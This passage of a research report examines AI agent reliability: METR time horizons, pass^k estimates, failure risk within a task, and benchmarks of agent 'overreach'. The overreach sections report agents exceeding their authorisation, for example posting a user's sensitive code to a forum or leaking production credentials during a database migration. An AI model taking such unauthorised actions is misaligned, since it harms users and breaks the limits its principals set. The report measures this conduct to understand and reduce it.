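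The trend is more certain than any single time horizon. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The task set at the time had few long tasks. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimated times for the rest.

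*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

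### Horizons at higher success rates

A horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that in August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Those two points give a β of about 0.81. If current models' curves have the same shape, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of about 6 minutes.

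The six-minute figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. The curve also fits short tasks poorly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relationship between task length and difficulty. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the human time.

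If the database move would take a skilled engineer six hours, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would, on the same curve, finish it 77% of the time. That is impressive for such a long job, but few companies would accept a 23% chance of failure when moving their customer records.

Real work also tends to be harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. In the database move, for example, nobody has written down that names may contain accents or that customers keep changing their addresses. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they were scored on the overall quality of their work as well as on automatic tests.

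OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs trained models.

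*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with METR's. At 80% success, METR's results imply horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap probably comes from different tasks and standards of success, so the exact ratios mean little. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees, even though two of them lead Epoch's index of general capability.

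### Finishing every time

A company that runs the same job every week needs to know how often the agent succeeds every time. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does, which suits a programmer who can pick the best of several attempts.) If an agent succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate is

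C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 4, it gives 70/210, or one third. Raising 0.8 to the fourth power gives 41%, which is too high on average, because chance errors in the 0.8 raise its fourth power more than they lower it.

Averaging over many tasks makes a bigger difference. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to its horizon. It always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved each task in the mixed group half the time, its average success rate would be 50%, the same as if every task were a coin toss, but its pass^k would be much higher for large k because it would still solve a third of the tasks every time.

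| Attempts that must all succeed | Every task is a coin toss | A third always, a third never, a third a coin toss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 6% | 35% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 33% |

Rehearsals are therefore more informative than you would expect from the average. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would still have a 50% chance of solving a task it had already solved three times. In the last column, that chance is 94%, because most of the tasks it solves three times in a row are tasks it always solves. The company could have the agent run S1 to S4 several times on a copy of the database and check the results. It can't rehearse S7 with real customers, and a copy won't include the orders that arrive during the real move.

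The repeated runs by Zhang and colleagues show the same clustering. A single run finished without overreach 75.7% of the time. If runs were independent, all three runs would do so in 43% of cases, but the actual figure was 63.6%. Agents overreached in at least one of the three runs in 24% of cases, compared with the 47% expected from independent runs at the overall rate of 19.2%. An agent that oversteps on a task is therefore likely to do so again, which makes rerunning it a poor remedy, but a rule written after the first incident could prevent many later ones.

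### Does the risk stay the same throughout a task?

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results, which is that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of work a person would need. Success then halves with every additional T minutes:

P(t) = 2^(−t/T).

This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps. It implies that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. For GPT-5, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the actual figure was 25. Agents do worse on short tasks than the formula predicts, and better on long ones.

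The flat region in Fithian's analysis also doesn't fit a constant risk of failure per minute. Constant risk implies that an agent with GPT-5's horizon would fail 1% of two-minute tasks and 14% of thirty-minute tasks, but Fithian's analysis suggests that the two should be about equally hard.

One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a run goes on. Another is that tasks of the same length carry very different risks of failure. Even if the risk were constant within each task, agents would fail early on the riskier tasks, and most of the long tasks they completed would be the safer ones. METR's results support the second explanation. If every task near the horizon carried the same risk, all six attempts would succeed on only a few percent of them, but GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third.

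The risk of error also seems to change within a run. Rahman and colleagues found that agents err far more often just after a wrong step than after a correct one. Mistakes may also come early. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error typically came at about step 7 of 27, whereas a constant risk would put it at about step 10, given that two-thirds of all their runs failed. Neither result is conclusive. Hard tasks produce more errors throughout, which could explain the first result, and an agent that has gone wrong may continue for many more steps, which makes its error look early.

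Assuming a constant risk of failure throughout a task still gives a useful first estimate of how success rates fall with task length across a large set of tasks. It doesn't describe a single run of the database move well, because the risk there is concentrated in certain steps and grows after the first mistake. A harness that checks the plan's early assumptions, and checks again after any failed command, would probably work better than one that spaces its checks evenly.

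### How often agents overreach

Zhang and colleagues started from 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and varied them to make 286 tasks. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as finishing, and which actions are out of bounds. In one, the user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. The harness doesn't block out-of-bounds actions, and the agent can ask a simulated user questions.

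| Model | Finished the task | Overreached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 17.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.6% |

Across the 24 agents, the completion rate and the overreach rate were uncorrelated, so an agent can be good at finishing tasks and still overreach often. But the agents used only four models, three of which finished about 95% of tasks, so ability varied too little to tell whether overreach will fall as models improve.

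More reasoning made almost no difference to how often agents overreached overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). It reduced overreach by about 3 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and increased it by about as much with Claude Sonnet 5. Agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures in their instructions or surroundings (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted malicious text (17.6%), so defences against attackers leave much of the problem unsolved. Whether the action would cause direct harm made no statistically significant difference to the rate of overreach.

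Agents overreached in 14.0% of runs where they asked the user a question before finishing, and in 21.6% of runs where they didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easy to see. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked a question and overreached, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action. The simulated user was also stricter than a real one. It refused every out-of-bounds proposal, while the people in Yan's experiment approved at least 40% of such requests.

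The wording of a request strongly affects whether an agent does more than the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested harmless requests with and without a sentence stating what the user had authorised. Claude Code never overreached when the sentence was included, but did so at a rate of 17.1% on the same scenarios when it was removed. The reported significance level implies that only about a dozen scenarios changed, so the exact rate is uncertain, but removing the sentence increased overreach by 12 to 17 percentage points for every model tested in both conditions.

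Qu and colleagues regard this as a flaw in tests that include such a sentence, because the agent can follow the stated limits without working out any itself. The same result is good news for users, and it agrees with the November rerun of AmPermBench, in which agents proposed no unauthorised actions once the request stated their limits.

*SNARE* (2026) found overreach in 19.5% of 10,000 runs of harmless tasks. One of the tasks closely resembles the database move. The user asked the agent only to move a legacy database to a new structure, and all four agents tested leaked the production credentials. They could have stayed within the task by referring to the credentials through environment variables, which let a program use a password without anyone copying it into a file.

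Agents probably overreach less often in everyday use than the roughly one task in five that these three results suggest, because ordinary requests are less likely to provoke it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach once, but they built their tasks from known incidents, and SNARE generated scenarios specifically to provoke overreach. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues gave each run only five minutes and counted only the actions on a fixed list, and a job as long as the database move offers many more opportunities to overstep.

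### What the harness adds as models improve

An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness. Davidovich and colleagues ran two models in each other's harnesses, Codex and xAI's Grok Build, on the same 89 command-line tasks.

| Model and harness | Full permissions | No administrator rights | Strictest policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build | 34.5% | 27.3% | 25.5% |
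| Grok 4.5 in Codex | 76.8% | 65.5% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

With full permissions, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 37 points lower in the other company's harness than in its own developer's, while Grok 4.5 scored only 5 points lower. The two models are 5 points apart in Codex and 47 points apart in Grok Build. Luna cost slightly less per run in Grok Build than in Codex, but about twice as much per completed task. The test didn't isolate which part of the harness caused the drops. Each model may be better adapted to the tools and instructions its own developer uses.

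For overreach, the model seems to matter more than the harness. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, average rates ranged from 15.4% to 23.7% across models, but only from 18.1% to 19.7% across harnesses. An individual model's rate can still vary between harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overreached in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's toolkit and 18.9% with Anthropic's. None of these harnesses had a way to stop an unauthorised action, so the comparison doesn't test approval gates. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a larger difference between harnesses in the study by Qu and colleagues. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which let the agent keep going, had substantially higher rates than OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

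Better models might need less help from the harness. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which rollback is also meant to provide. We can roughly check this by comparing how much each system in the rollback experiments described earlier helped weaker and stronger models.

| System and model | Success without rollback | Gain from rollback | Share of failures removed |
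| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentRewind, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 17.5 points | 26% |
| AgentRewind, GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 25.6 points | 68% |
| RIR, Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 7.8 points | 13% |
| RIR, DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 6.5 points | 18% |
| RIR, Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 4.6 points | 16% |

RIR adds fewer percentage points as the model improves, mostly because fewer failures remain, but it removes nearly the same share of them. With AgentRewind, the stronger model gained more both in percentage points and in the share of failures removed, perhaps because it was better at choosing where to return and explaining what had gone wrong. Five results from two systems are too few to establish a trend, and GA-Rollback made DeepSeek-V3 worse. Still, nothing here suggests that good rollback stops being useful as models improve.

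No published trial has tested planning, rollback and approval gates separately and together on the same agent. MettleBench compared rollback with a safety reviewer but had no version with both, and Cordon combines delayed effects with a final check but doesn't vary the planning. The benefits can't simply be added up, because a gate could let more actions through if rollback could undo them, and a safety reviewer as strict as the one on MettleBench might leave the agent with little work to roll back.

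A full trial would need eight versions of the agent, one for each combination of the three mechanisms, and would have to count unauthorised and irreversible actions as well as completed tasks. Because serious damage is rare, researchers would need about 2,300 runs of each version, or more than 18,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in such damage from 2% of runs to 1%.
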